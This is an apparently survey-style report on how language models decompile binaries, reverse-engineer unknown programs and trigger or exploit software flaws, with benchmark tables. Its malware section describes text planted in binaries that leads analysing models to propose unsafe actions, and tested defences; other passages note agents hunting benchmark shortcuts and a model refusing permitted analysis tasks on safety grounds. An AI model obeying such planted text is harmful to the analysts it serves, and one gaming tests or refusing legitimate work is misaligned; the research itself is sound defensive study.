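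Name accuracy has a similar weakness. Under exact matching, `amount` counts as wrong if the programmer wrote `price`, although `amount` would help a reader almost as much. Studies of names and types are also hard to compare because they have used different datasets, measures and ways of preparing the data. Won and Ma (2026) built *REBENCH* to fix this. It combines existing datasets, covers several processors and optimisation levels, and establishes the correct answers from records of where each variable sits in memory. The language models they tested had difficulty with the more complex tasks. Radey and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, BinMetric, which covers a wider range of skills with 1,000 questions about common binary-analysis tasks.

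### What the strongest systems achieve

Kohli and colleagues tested eight methods on 500 C functions from ExeBench. They compiled each one for nine types of processor at five optimisation settings, with and without symbols, which gave 45,000 samples. The table shows percentages, except for the last column, which is the gain in R2I over Ghidra's own output:

| Method | Input | Compiles with its caller | Passes the tests | Readability gain |
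|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | pseudocode | 64 | 58 | 0.05 |
| FidelityGPT | pseudocode | 47 | 35 | 0.42 |
| SK2Decompile | pseudocode | 53 | 33 | 0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile, refinement | pseudocode | 42 | 26 | 0.10 |
| DeGPT | pseudocode | 30 | 25 | 0.31 |
| SCCDEC | assembly | 18 | 7 | −0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile, end-to-end | assembly | 14 | 5 | −0.47 |
| Nova | assembly | 9 | 3 | −0.29 |

Every refinement method did better than every end-to-end method. Part of the reason is that the end-to-end models were trained on assembly for one type of processor, x86-64, while Ghidra's pseudocode looks much the same for all nine processor types. The methods also used different models. In a smaller, controlled test, Kohli and colleagues gave one general-purpose model, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, the same functions as raw bytes, assembly, Ghidra's intermediate notation and Ghidra's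 pseudocode. The pseudocode again gave the best results.

Agent4Decompile uses a general-purpose model, here also Gemma 4, rather than a specially trained one. It runs the model in a loop that checks the code's syntax, compiles it, executes it and feeds back the errors. The other methods got no such feedback. In the controlled test, one round of feedback on compiler errors raised Gemma's re-execution rate by about a quarter but made the code less readable, because the model added code just to get it to compile.

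Re-execution rates fell steadily as the compiler optimised more. Agent4Decompile's output passed the tests 41% of the time on the compact instruction set that many small embedded devices use. Removing the symbols barely affected how well the best methods recovered a function's behaviour.

SK2Decompile trains two models, one to recover the structure and the other to choose names. Both learn from examples and then through reinforcement learning. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) describes the rewards. The structure model gets 0 if its code doesn't compile, and otherwise 1 plus a bonus of up to 1 for using the same placeholder names as the reference. The naming model is rewarded for choosing names similar to the originals. Neither reward depends on whether the code behaves correctly.

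A newer refinement system, *ASAP* (2026), gives its model the assembly code as well as Ghidra's pseudocode. On BringUpBench, another set of C programs, it reached an average re-execution rate of 34.4%. SK2Decompile, working from IDA Pro's pseudocode, reached 27.0%, and raw Ghidra output reached 4.8%.

Better training data also helps. Much of ExeBench's code compiles only with generated stand-ins for missing types, such as a struct with a single field called `dummy`. For *Decompile-Bench*, Tan, Tian and colleagues (2025) instead compiled 3,961 real open-source projects. They matched each function in the binaries to its source using debugging information, which records the source line each instruction came from. Removing duplicates and trivial functions reduced 100 million pairs to 2 million.

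Further training on a tenth of the filtered pairs raised the small end-to-end LLM4Decompile model's re-execution rate on a C version of HumanEval from 16.2% to 20.9%, compared with 18.2% for IDA Pro. Training on an equal number of unfiltered pairs lowered the rate slightly, to 15.9%, so the gain depended on the filtering.

Scores from different papers shouldn't be ranked together. On C versions of HumanEval, Tan and colleagues report that Ghidra's output passes the tests 14% of the time, while Liu and colleagues report 81%. The studies may have used different compiler settings or treated placeholders such as `undefined8` differently. Defining these placeholders can make a function work that otherwise wouldn't compile. A model that beats Ghidra at re-execution may therefore only be producing code that needs fewer fixes before it compiles.

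All these methods work mainly on single functions. Agents that analyse whole programs also have to understand how the functions fit together. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *Reveree* that on hard challenges these agents tend to recover a binary's structure but fail to understand what it does.

### Readable code that does something else

Suppose the model that cleaned up `pay` also adds a check:

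```c
if (amount <= 0 || account->balance < amount) {
    return false;
}
```

Carefully written payment code usually checks for negative prices, but the binary doesn't. If the balance is 100 and someone calls the original function with a price of −50, the balance rises to 150, whereas the new version rejects the payment. Tests with prices of 10, 50 and 200 would not reveal the difference, and an analyst who read only the new version would miss the flaw.

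Liu and colleagues looked for such differences by exploring each original function with a fuzzer, a program that generates many varied inputs. They ran the original and the decompiled version on the same inputs and compared the return values and the changes to memory. In an ExeBench function called `decode6`, which converts a position in a sequence into coordinates, SK2Decompile merged two variables that are equal except near the right-hand edge. Its version passed all ten of ExeBench's tests, none of which reached the edge, but matched the original on only 70 of 100 new inputs. Raw Ghidra and Hex-Rays output matched on all 100.

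Across three established test sets, 4.9% of the decompiled functions that passed every supplied test behaved differently on some new input. The problem was larger in 291 functions from real software libraries. The figures are percentages of those functions:

| System | Input | Compiles | Matches on every input | Differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | machine code | 75 | 74 | 1 |
| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra output | 90 | 62 | 28 |
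| DeGPT with a newer model | Ghidra output | 74 | 69 | 5 |
| Hex-Rays | machine code | 81 | 78 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hex-Rays output | 80 | 71 | 9 |
| SK2Decompile | Hex-Rays output | 41 | 32 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | assembly | 41 | 28 | 13 |

LLM4Decompile's output compiled for far more functions than Ghidra's, but was correct for fewer. It got 42 functions right that Ghidra had got wrong or left uncompilable, but failed on 77 that Ghidra had got right. Even GLM-5.2, a large general-purpose model from 2026, made Hex-Rays output slightly less reliable. These figures may undercount errors, because the fuzzer can't try every input.

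Liu and colleagues trace many of the differences to details that the models invent. To replace an expression like `*(int *)(param_1 + 4)` with a named field, a model has to supply a name and a type that the binary doesn't contain. Among functions that compiled, 53% of those with an invented field, type or function call behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those without one. Functions with complicated types are also harder in other ways, so invention may not explain the whole gap. But DeGPT, which edits the pseudocode in place and invents very little, stayed close to Ghidra.

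The same study included 287 functions with publicly known vulnerabilities. In 25 of them, LLM4Decompile's version no longer crashed on the input that crashes the original. This never happened with raw Ghidra output, so someone looking for flaws would have had a better chance with Ghidra's code, even though it is less readable.

Gao, Cui and colleagues (2025) had earlier found the same conflict between readability and accuracy in *DecompileBench*. They took 23,400 functions from 130 real programs, put the decompiled versions back into the programs, and checked whether the programs still took the same branches the same number of times. Hex-Rays passed this check for 42% of functions, GPT-4o for 35% and LLM4Decompile for 16%. Hex-Rays's pass rate fell from 52% on unoptimised code to 36% at the highest optimisation setting.

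GPT-4o-mini sometimes got code to compile by replacing an incomplete function call with a call to a function that didn't exist. The compiler only gave a warning, and the program failed when it ran.

To compare readability, Gao and colleagues had a language model judge the outputs in pairs, and it generally preferred those written by language models. MLM, a commercial decompilation model, scored 1581 on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, against 1162 for Hex-Rays. On the usual scale, that gap means MLM would win about 92% of comparisons with Hex-Rays. Two human experts largely agreed with the judging model, but they checked only 30 samples. MLM's code passed the behaviour check for only 20% of functions.

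Gao and colleagues recommend conventional decompilers when accuracy is critical and language models when an analyst needs to understand a program quickly. An analyst can also use both, reading the model's version first and checking anything important against the conventional decompiler's output or the machine code.

### Languages other than C

Almost all of this evidence concerns C. Ghidra and Hex-Rays also print C-like pseudocode whatever language the programmer used, which causes problems for languages that work differently from C. A Go binary, for example, contains code that reclaims unused memory and switches between tasks, and a Rust binary checks that each position in a list exists before using it. The pseudocode mixes all of this with the program's own logic.

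To compare languages, Kohli and colleagues took 50 C functions and had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 translate them into five others, with tests to confirm that the translations worked. They compiled everything for x86-64 at two optimisation settings. Gemma 4 then tried to recover each function from Ghidra's pseudocode, with one round of compiler feedback, either in its original language or in C. The figures are re-execution rates in percent:

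| Original language | Recovered in the same language | Recovered in C |
|---|---|---|
| C | 59 | 59 |
| Go | 16 | at most 16 |
| C++ | 12 | 27 |
| Fortran | 11 | 29 |
| Rust | 1 | 10 |
| Ada | 1 | 13 |

In 80% to 88% of the C++ and Rust cases, the recovered code compiled but the test program couldn't call it, because the function's arguments or return type were wrong. The very low figure for Rust therefore doesn't show that the model recovered almost none of the code's behaviour. In Fortran, most of the recovered functions ran but gave wrong answers. The results in C are probably a better guide to how much of the behaviour the model recovered, and they are still much lower for the other languages than for C itself.

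The test was small and used a mid-sized open model, so a stronger model might do better. But real Rust or C++ programs could be harder, because the test's short functions were translated from C and probably use few of the features that set those languages apart.

Bytecode often keeps more information than machine code. Android apps written in Java or Kotlin normally retain their class names, method names and argument types, unless the developer has obfuscated them. JADX, a conventional decompiler, can therefore often produce fairly readable Java without a language model. Some systems use a model only after decompilation. LAMD, for example, uses GPT-4o-mini to check JADX's output for malware, according to Radey and colleagues. Many apps also contain machine code compiled from C, which needs a different decompiler.

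WebAssembly keeps function boundaries, loop nesting and basic number types, but it loses structs and usually variable names. Radey and colleagues describe WaDec, which converts the bytecode to its text form, splits that text at the loops and has a fine-tuned model decompile each part.

Decompiling bytecode is probably easier for models too, but none of these studies tests the same programs as both bytecode and machine code. Kohli and colleagues left out six model-based methods for WebAssembly and blockchain programs because their survey covered only physical processors.

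## How well do AI agents reverse-engineer unknown programs?

A decompiler makes a binary easier to read, but someone still has to work out what the whole program does and use that knowledge, for example to open the program's files or remove it from a computer. AI agents can attempt the entire job by using a decompiler, running the program, and writing small programs to test their ideas.

### Reading, running and testing

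Suppose an old photo program saves pictures in its own file format. Its maker has gone out of business, and a user wants to open the pictures in something else. An agent with a copy of the program might work like this:

1. It checks which processor the binary is for and whether function names are still present.
2. It decompiles the code that saves a picture. The code writes two numbers ahead of the picture data, and another function multiplies the same two numbers. They could be the width and the height.
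3. It runs the program and saves a blank picture 3 pixels wide and 5 high. The file starts with the bytes `03 00 00 00 05 00 00 00`, which fits the guess.
4. Those bytes leave open whether a number can take up more than one byte, so the agent saves a picture 300 pixels wide. The file now starts with `2c 01`. Since `2c` stands for 44 and 300 = 44 + 1 × 256, the width takes up at least two bytes, with the smaller part first.
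5. It writes a decoder, tries it on pictures it has saved itself, and corrects it until they come out right.

Agents read a program's code to form a hypothesis and run the program to check it. Radey and colleagues found that every system they reviewed that could run a binary also examined its code.

Decompiled code can be too long for a model to take in at once, and an agent that reads it in pieces may miss how a variable in one piece affects another. Running the program can reveal behaviour that is hard to find by reading, such as code that the program downloads after it starts. But some programs stop if they have to wait too long, and Radey and colleagues expect this to cause problems for agents, which need time to think between steps.

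### A test with private programs

The most demanding public results come from SRE-Bench, the benchmark for which Spence and colleagues wrote 19 private programs. Spence and colleagues published it in August 2026, and a later revision covers newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. The programs average about 16,900 lines of C, C++, Rust or Go, and come in five types:

| Type | Programs | What the agent has to do |
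|---|---|---|
| Network client | 4 | work out an encrypted protocol and write a client that gets through all its stages |
| Game | 4 | trigger six hidden behaviours that the manual doesn't mention |
| File compressor | 4 | write the missing decompressor and restore six archives exactly |
| Imitation malware | 4 | write a tool that undoes six kinds of damage and leaves harmless files alone |
| Device firmware | 3 | gain control of a simulated chip in six steps |

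Each program apart from the firmware comes in 16 versions. Eight are unprotected and cover every combination of three build choices: whether the compiler optimised the code, whether the binary keeps its symbols, and whether it contains its own copies of the libraries it uses. The other eight have different sets of protections. With two versions of each firmware program, there are 262 binaries in total. Each has six separately graded tasks, for a total of 1,572 tasks.

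The protections use 44 techniques. They keep the code encrypted until it runs, look for signs of analysis tools, and hide part of their own logic in a private virtual machine. Most of the checks feed their results into the calculation of the decryption key without reporting them, so if they detect an analysis tool, the code decrypts into nonsense. Spence and colleagues claim only that the protections make analysis take more work, not that they are unbreakable.

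During development, the team also had agents look for ways to score without doing the work. In one early build, an agent found a hidden game behaviour by searching the binary for readable text, which still included the behaviour's internal name. The team removed the name and added an automatic check for similar leaks.

### What refusals do to the scores

Spence and colleagues first tested eight models as customers get them, with the companies' cyber safeguards switched on. All eight used the same simple harness at their highest reasoning setting, with up to 500 steps and six hours per binary. The agents had standard analysis tools, including Ghidra and a debugger, and got no feedback on their scores. "Solved" means that all six tasks succeeded:

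| Model | Graded | Solved | Solved, % of graded | Solved, % of all 262 | Mean score (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 149 | 82.3 | 56.9 | 5.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 80 | 31.5 | 30.5 | 3.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 60 | 26.9 | 22.9 | 2.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 32 | 12.5 | 12.2 | 1.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 10 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1.02 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
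| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.21 |

A run has no grade if the model refused the task or ran out of context. Most of Grok's missing grades are due to context limits, while Astra often refused on safety grounds, although none of the tasks required an exploit against real software. Astra's 82.3% success rate counts only graded runs. Across all 262 binaries, it fully solved 56.9%.

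The missing results are not a random sample, because Astra has no graded result for any of the 64 game binaries. Games were its hardest type of program in a later test without safeguards, so its 82.3% leaves out its weakest area. Fable 5.1's 39 missing results also seem to be mostly for a type it did badly on. Its published averages are consistent with each other only if nearly all 39 were for malware, where its mean score was 0.19 out of 6.

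Spending more did not reliably produce better results. Astra averaged 61 model calls and $13.50 per binary, while Sol averaged 196 calls and $42.50. GLM-5.2 cost $26.60 per binary and solved none.

The 262 binaries are also versions of only 19 programs. A model that understands one version of a game has a good chance of understanding the others, so the results are weaker evidence about programs in general than results from 262 unrelated binaries would be.

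### Results without safeguards or budget caps

Spence and colleagues also report internal tests of five OpenAI and Anthropic models with cyber safeguards off and no budget cap. The OpenAI models ran in Codex and the Anthropic models in Claude Code, the companies' own harnesses. At the highest reasoning setting, each model made four attempts per binary. The figures are percentages of full solutions, and the last four columns break down pass@1 by type of program:

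| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | Network | Files | Games | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0 | 99.2 | 94.5 | 99.6 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1 | 98.1 | 89.8 | 99.6 | 53.5 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 56.8 | 72.5 | 96.5 | 91.4 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8 | 68.7 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 12.5 | 20.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9 | 61.8 | 98.4 | 99.6 | 5.1 | 8.2 |

All five models did well on network clients and file compressors, but their results differed widely on games and malware. One possible reason is that an agent can check its work more easily in some tasks than in others. It can test a decompressor by compressing a file, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original. But hidden behaviour in a game happens without any sign, and a malware clean-up tool may appear to work even though it has missed something or deleted a harmless file.

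More reasoning effort raised Sol's success rate from 5.8% of binaries per attempt at its medium setting to 55.8% at its maximum, where it produced about eight times as many tokens. Astra solved 72.2% at its medium setting with about a seventh of the tokens that Sol used at its maximum. Sol's rise from 30.5% of all binaries in the public test can't be attributed to any one change, because the safeguards, budget and harness all changed together.

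Adding one sentence to the task instructions about how the grader judges malware clean-up raised Opus 5.5's pass@1 from 76.3% to 82.1%, so unclear instructions probably caused some of its earlier failures. If the whole gain came from the 64 malware binaries, its success rate on those rose by about 24 points. The same sentence raised Mythos 5.1's pass@1 by only 0.6 points.

Some of the authors work at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models hold the top places, and OpenAI mentions the benchmark in its announcement of Astra. Outsiders can't repeat the internal tests because those used versions of the models without safeguards, which customers can't access. The programs are also private, but researchers can ask the team to test a model on them. Astra also came first in the public setting, where every model used the same harness, so its lead doesn't depend on the internal tests. The team used OpenAI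 and Anthropic models to help search for shortcuts, so it may have closed more of the shortcuts that those models tend to find.

### Choosing the correct attempt

Astra made four attempts at each of 262 binaries, and 126 of the 1,048 attempts fell short of a full solution. All four attempts succeeded on 191 binaries, all four failed on two, and the results were mixed on the other 69. The pass@4 score of 99.2% counts those 69 as solved because the private grader can identify the successful attempts. A user without the grader who picks one of the four attempts at random has an 88.0% chance of getting a full solution.

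Taking the most common answer would not reliably close this gap, because only one of four attempts succeeded on 13 of the 69 binaries. The answers are also programs or long series of actions, so two correct ones may look quite different.

Spence and colleagues suggest having the agent choose one of its four attempts before grading, but they have not tested this. Such a test would show how much of the 11-point gap an agent can close by checking its own work.

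### Source language, missing names and protection

In the public test, most models did best on programs written in C. Sol averaged 4.24 points out of 6 on C programs, 3.64 on C++, 3.43 on Rust and 3.39 on Go. Spence and colleagues think this is partly because decompilers print C-like code and partly because of the training data. Sol scored about a fifth lower on Rust than on C, a much smaller drop than in Kohli and colleagues' decompilation test. An agent can complete the task without producing a working copy of every function, as long as it understands enough of the program.

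Astra had the opposite order in the public test, averaging 5.22 points in C and 5.89 in Go, but these averages include no games. In the internal test, it solved the C game in 91% of attempts, the Go game in 63% and the Rust game in 36%. C was also narrowly its best language overall. The four games behave identically, so the difference most likely comes from their languages and how programmers use them. But each language has only one game, and small choices in how a team writes a program could also matter.

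Optimisation and built-in libraries make binaries much harder for human analysts to understand, but they hardly affected the four strongest models. Removing symbols, such as function names, lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71%. It lowered the scores of Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 by 10% to 15% and did not affect Astra's. The weaker models apparently relied on function names to understand the code.

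Protection separated the models most clearly. The comparison uses the same build in both cases, with optimisation, without symbols and with built-in libraries:

| Model | Unprotected (of 6) | Protected (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.83 | 5.73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.69 | 2.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.32 |

No other model scored above 0.33 on protected binaries. Fable 5.1 scored higher than Sol on the unprotected versions but far lower on the protected ones, so its lower overall score doesn't mean it understood ordinary binaries less well. However, its missing malware results probably raised its unprotected score.

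The protections may work mainly by using up an agent's budget. Each point cost Sol 3.4 times as much on protected binaries as on unprotected ones, and Astra 1.5 times as much. In the internal test, which had no budget cap, Sol fully solved 64% of unprotected binaries per attempt and 44% to 50% of protected ones, depending on the set of protections. Mythos 5.1's rate fell less, from 54% to between 50% and 53%. The two tests used different harnesses and measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that protections that stop an agent with a limited budget may only delay one with a larger budget.

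### Recognising a program or analysing it

Private programs are expensive to write, so it is worth asking whether they change the results. DAPLab, the Columbia University group that presents the benchmark, gives the risk of recognition as one reason for the effort. Spence and colleagues tested that risk with three file compressors. They gave Sol and GPT-5.5 the same task on eight unprotected builds of each:

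| Program | Solved by Sol | Sol's cost | Solved by GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | $0.90 | 8 of 8 | $1.60 |
| Public gzip code with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8 | $2.19 | 8 of 8 | $2.78 |
| New, realistic size | 7 of 8 | $31.45 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 |

The small program was easy even though it was new to the models, so novelty alone doesn't make a binary hard to reverse-engineer. The gzip variant is based on widely used software, and both models solved it in about ten minutes. The two models differed only on the large new program, which took over an hour and a half on average.

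Spence and colleagues conclude that a benchmark needs programs that are both new and large. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't show how much of the gzip result is due to agents remembering gzip. The large new compressor combines six modified compression methods with its own error correction, so it may be more complicated than gzip. A fairer comparison would use a public compressor of similar complexity. All three programs also do the same kind of job, so recognition might help more or less with a game or a network client.

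A model that uses general knowledge, such as how compression works, to analyze an unknown format is not cheating, just as a human analyst would not be.

### Smaller and different benchmarks

Other recent benchmarks use much smaller programs. Spence and colleagues give these figures for three of them and their own:

| Benchmark | Test cases | Average lines of code | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrackMeBench | 12 | 36 | find an input that the program accepts |
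| AgentRE-Bench | 13 | 64 | reconstruct malware-like behaviour |
| CREBench | 432 | 526 | analyse an encryption program and recover its secret |
| SRE-Bench | 262 | 16,916 | complete six tasks that depend on the program's behaviour |

*CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) tests agents on practice puzzles whose solution is a password, a file or a key generator. An agent had five minutes and up to three submissions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 12 new puzzles, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and Moonshot's Kimi K2 solved five. GPT-5.5 fully solved only 10 of the 262 binaries in SRE-Bench, where it had up to six hours for each.

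CrackMeBench's pass@3 counts three submissions within one run, rather than the usual three separate runs. It equaled pass@1 for every model, so no model solved a puzzle after a wrong first answer. Some agents found the code that checks the password but kept exploring until time ran out. On puzzles that require a program to generate a valid key for any username, others wrote programs that worked only for the example they had seen.

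The models did worse on eight public puzzles, even though solutions to such puzzles are often online. GPT-5.5 solved three, Opus 4.7 solved two and Kimi solved one. David and Gervais attribute this to the public puzzles' greater complexity and the short time limit.

*CREBench* (2026) combines 48 standard encryption algorithms with three kinds of insecure key handling and three difficulty levels. It scores naming the algorithm, extracting the key, rewriting the code and recovering the hidden text separately, so a model can get credit for recognising a well-known algorithm even if it fails to use it. Human experts did better than the eight models tested. Spence and colleagues point out that 39 of the 48 programs are slightly modified public code, so the benchmark's scores are hard to apply to private programs.

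In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave agents a program's binary and documentation and asked them to write source code that behaves the same. The tests compare the two programs' behaviour on many inputs, so agents can organise their code as they like. Models tended to put everything into a single file, unlike the original programmers.

Spence and colleagues note that ProgramBench doesn't allow decompilers and that its targets include well-known programs such as the database SQLite. An agent therefore learns mostly from the manual and from running the program, and may also remember the original. The benchmark is a good test of whether agents can reproduce documented behaviour, but it provides little evidence about how well they handle undocumented code.

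### Where agents get stuck

A score doesn't show why an agent failed, so in the Reveree study, Benkraouda and colleagues tracked nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, through eight stages of solving a puzzle. The 88 puzzles came from hacking contests, and each hides a secret text, called a flag, that the agent has to recover. The stages run from identifying the file type to submitting the flag. Fixed rules detected actions such as writing a program to solve the puzzle, while a language model judged whether the agent had understood the code. A human expert agreed with the language model on 53 of 60 such judgements.

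On the harder of the two puzzle collections, successful and failed runs were equally likely to work out the program's control flow (54% of each), but they differed in the later steps. The agent recognised the main algorithm in 76% of successful runs and 46% of failed ones, and worked out what a valid input had to look like in 49% of successful runs and 19% of failed ones. Successful agents tended to move from reading the code to writing a program that solved the puzzle, while failed agents often repeated commands and reread the same code.

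Benkraouda and colleagues then gave agents that had failed more money, more rounds or an instruction not to give up. With each change, the agents solved only 10% to 15% of the tasks they had failed, and they might have solved some of those on a second try anyway. The researchers conclude that the models lacked ability rather than resources.

That conclusion may hold only for these models and fairly small increases, such as from $3 to $5 per puzzle. Raising the reasoning setting made Opus 4.7 slightly worse at the puzzles, whereas Sol improved almost tenfold on SRE-Bench. The newer model may use extra reasoning better, or extra reasoning may help more with large programs than with short puzzles.

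The study also looked for signs that the models had memorized puzzles. Opus 4.7 produced the complete flag for 7.4% of the easier puzzles and none of the harder ones when it saw only the description, not the binary. When the researchers changed the names of harder puzzles that a model had already solved, GPT-5's success rate fell by 30 percentage points and Opus 4.7's by about 8.

Some of that drop is probably due to chance. The researchers counted only puzzles that the model had solved in its one earlier attempt, and a model that solves a puzzle once won't always solve it again. Running the same puzzles a second time under their original names would have shown how much of the drop was due to the new names.

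### Malware and misleading text

Evidence from real closed-source software is more scattered. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a case in which Astra found a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device by reverse-engineering one of its system components. SRE-Bench uses harmless imitation malware that acts only inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it can't affect anything else. A good score shows that an agent can trace and undo the six kinds of behaviour the benchmark's designers built in, but real malware may do things they did not think of.

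Cost also limits what agents can do here. Spence and colleagues cite an estimate of about 732,000 new malicious files per day. At Astra's average cost of $13.50 per binary, analysing them all would cost almost $10 million a day. Such agents are therefore more practical for selected files than for every new one.

Malware authors can also put text in a binary to mislead the AI system analyzing it, since the model sees this text alongside the analyst's instructions. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites reports from three security companies that found such text in malicious software.

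He tested the effect with pairs of harmless programs that passed the same behaviour checks. Only one program in each pair contained misleading text. Across 20 programs and two models, the models proposed the unsafe action that the text called for in 35 of 40 cases, and never for the 40 clean versions. Marking everything from the binary as data lowered the number to 15. A separate program then compared each proposed action with what the analyst had allowed. It blocked all 15 unsafe actions and let through all 40 legitimate requests.

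The models only proposed these actions and did not carry them out. In a further test with 16 other programs and output from real analysis tools, the models made no unsafe proposals, so the danger depends a good deal on the setup. It is greatest when a system lets an agent run any command it chooses, as Radey and colleagues found that several of the systems they examined do.

Misleading text can also distort an agent's conclusions even when it contains no instructions. If three tools display the same false statement from a binary, it can look like three independent pieces of evidence. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that checked whether a claim had enough support but not where the support came from, and it accepted all 32 false claims. A version that counted evidence from the same source only once accepted none of the false claims and still accepted all 32 true ones.

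Spence and colleagues tried to protect the program by planting notices that asked AI systems not to analyse it, but this didn't work. Sol and an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.8, immediately recognised that the notices had no effect on the program, and in one configuration the notice helped an agent find the protected code. Models may dismiss an open request to stop more easily than text that misrepresents its source.

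## Can models find and exploit flaws in software in any language?

An agent can work out what a program does and still miss the mistakes in it. Many mistakes are of little use to an attacker, so finding one may not be enough to break the program's security. Benchmarks test different parts of this work, and the same model can score above 80% on one part and close to zero on another.

### Noticing, triggering and exploiting

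Suppose a photo program calls the `area` function to work out how much memory a picture needs. An attacker has to get through three stages:

1. Notice the flaw, here a product that can be too large for a C `int`.
2. Trigger it. The attacker needs a picture file that makes the running program go wrong. If the program rejects very large pictures before it calls `area`, the flaw exists but nobody can reach it.
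3. Exploit it. The attacker has to turn the malfunction into something useful, such as reading private data or running code of their own. Often the program just crashes, and nothing more comes of it.

Security researchers call an input that triggers a flaw a proof of concept. It may be all that developers need to find and fix the flaw, so the first two stages matter most to defenders. Browsers and operating systems also have defences that make the third stage harder without fixing the flaw, such as putting data at random addresses or confining risky code to a sandbox.

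A model could do very well at the third stage, exploiting flaws, and still be poor at the first, finding them, because exploit benchmarks usually give the agent a good deal of information about the flaw.

### How the language shapes the flaws

C and C++ let a program use almost any memory address without checking it, so the program can write past the end of a list or keep using memory it has already released. Rust, Go and Java prevent most such errors by checking list positions before using them and by not letting ordinary code use released memory.

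Other flaws don't depend on memory. A faithful translation of the `pay` function into Rust or Java would still accept negative prices. This is a logic flaw, meaning that the program runs as written but the code specifies the wrong behavior. An injection flaw occurs when a program inserts a user's text into a command for another system, such as a database, in a way that lets the text change what the command does. Most languages have libraries that prevent this, but programmers have to use them.

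| Flaw | C and C++ | Rust, Go and Java |
|---|---|---|
| Writing past the end of a list | possible | the program stops with an error |
| Using memory after releasing it | possible | ordinary code can't do it |
| Accepting a negative price | possible | possible |
| Letting a user's text alter a database command | possible | possible |

The protection is incomplete because Rust lets programmers switch off some checks in marked sections, and programs in all three languages can call libraries written in C.

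A language's safety also depends on the software that runs it. JavaScript programs can't normally write past the end of a list, but V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, is mostly C++. A flaw in V8 can let a JavaScript program do things the language forbids. To exploit such a flaw, an agent has to read C++ and write JavaScript or WebAssembly.

### Does the skill carry over between languages?

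Some skill at finding flaws should transfer between languages, because the missing check in `pay` is the same mistake in every language, and models appear to store some programming concepts in a form that several languages share. But a model also has to know each language's hazards. For example, a warning about overflow is correct for the C version of `area` but wrong for the Python version.

A direct test would put the same flaw into equivalent programs in several languages and compare how often a model finds it. The benchmarks that cover many languages don't do this. *CWE-bench* (2026) has 250 tasks in eight languages. In each task, an agent has to find and repair flaws that the researchers inserted into a real open-source project. The agent receives a description of the threats the project faces but no diagnosis of the flaws. The flaws belong to 185 types, so there can be few examples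 of most types in any one language. If a model scored lower in Go than in Java, the reason might be that the Go flaws were harder, not that the model was worse at Go.

Two other benchmarks listed in *CWE-bench*, LiveCVEBench and PatchEval, use real, published flaws. LiveCVEBench has 190 tasks in 14 languages and gives the agent a bug report. PatchEval has 230 tasks in three languages and gives the agent a description of the flaw. Both therefore test repair more than detection.

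Without matched programs, the evidence on transfer between languages is indirect. It is also skewed toward C and C++, the main languages in the benchmarks with the most detailed results on triggering and exploiting flaws.

### Triggering known flaws

CyberGym tests the second stage on 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. The agent gets source code and a description of the flaw and must produce an input that crashes the faulty version but not the repaired one. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for verified defenders, scored 85.6%.

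The two OpenAI models are less than four points apart on CyberGym, but on ExploitGym, which requires working exploits, GPT-5.5 scores 26% and the Cyber version scores 39.5%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a similar problem in comparisons of GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has not generally released. Both models scored close to the maximum on many older benchmarks, which hid a large difference in their ability to write exploits.

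*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticises CyberGym for making the search too easy. CyberGym's programs take their input through a small test harness, so an agent can succeed by altering a few bytes of input without studying much of the code. The description given to the agent can also name the faulty function.

Their own benchmark has 344 known flaws in V8, in SpiderMonkey (the JavaScript engine in Firefox) and in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each target has millions of lines of code. The agent learns which source files to examine, what type of flaw to look for and what kind of error to expect, but not the cause or the original proof of concept. It has 90 minutes and may not use a fuzzer. The figures are percentages of flaws triggered:

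| Model | V8 | SpiderMonkey | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.6 | 44.2 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 25.0 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.3 | 27.9 | 39.4 |
| GLM-5 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

The three strongest models did better on Linux than on the browser engines. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how directly an input can reach a flaw. A program uses the kernel's services through a documented list of calls, so the agent mainly has to find the right calls and put them in the right order. A JavaScript program reaches a flaw in the engine only indirectly, by getting the engine's compiler into a particular state.

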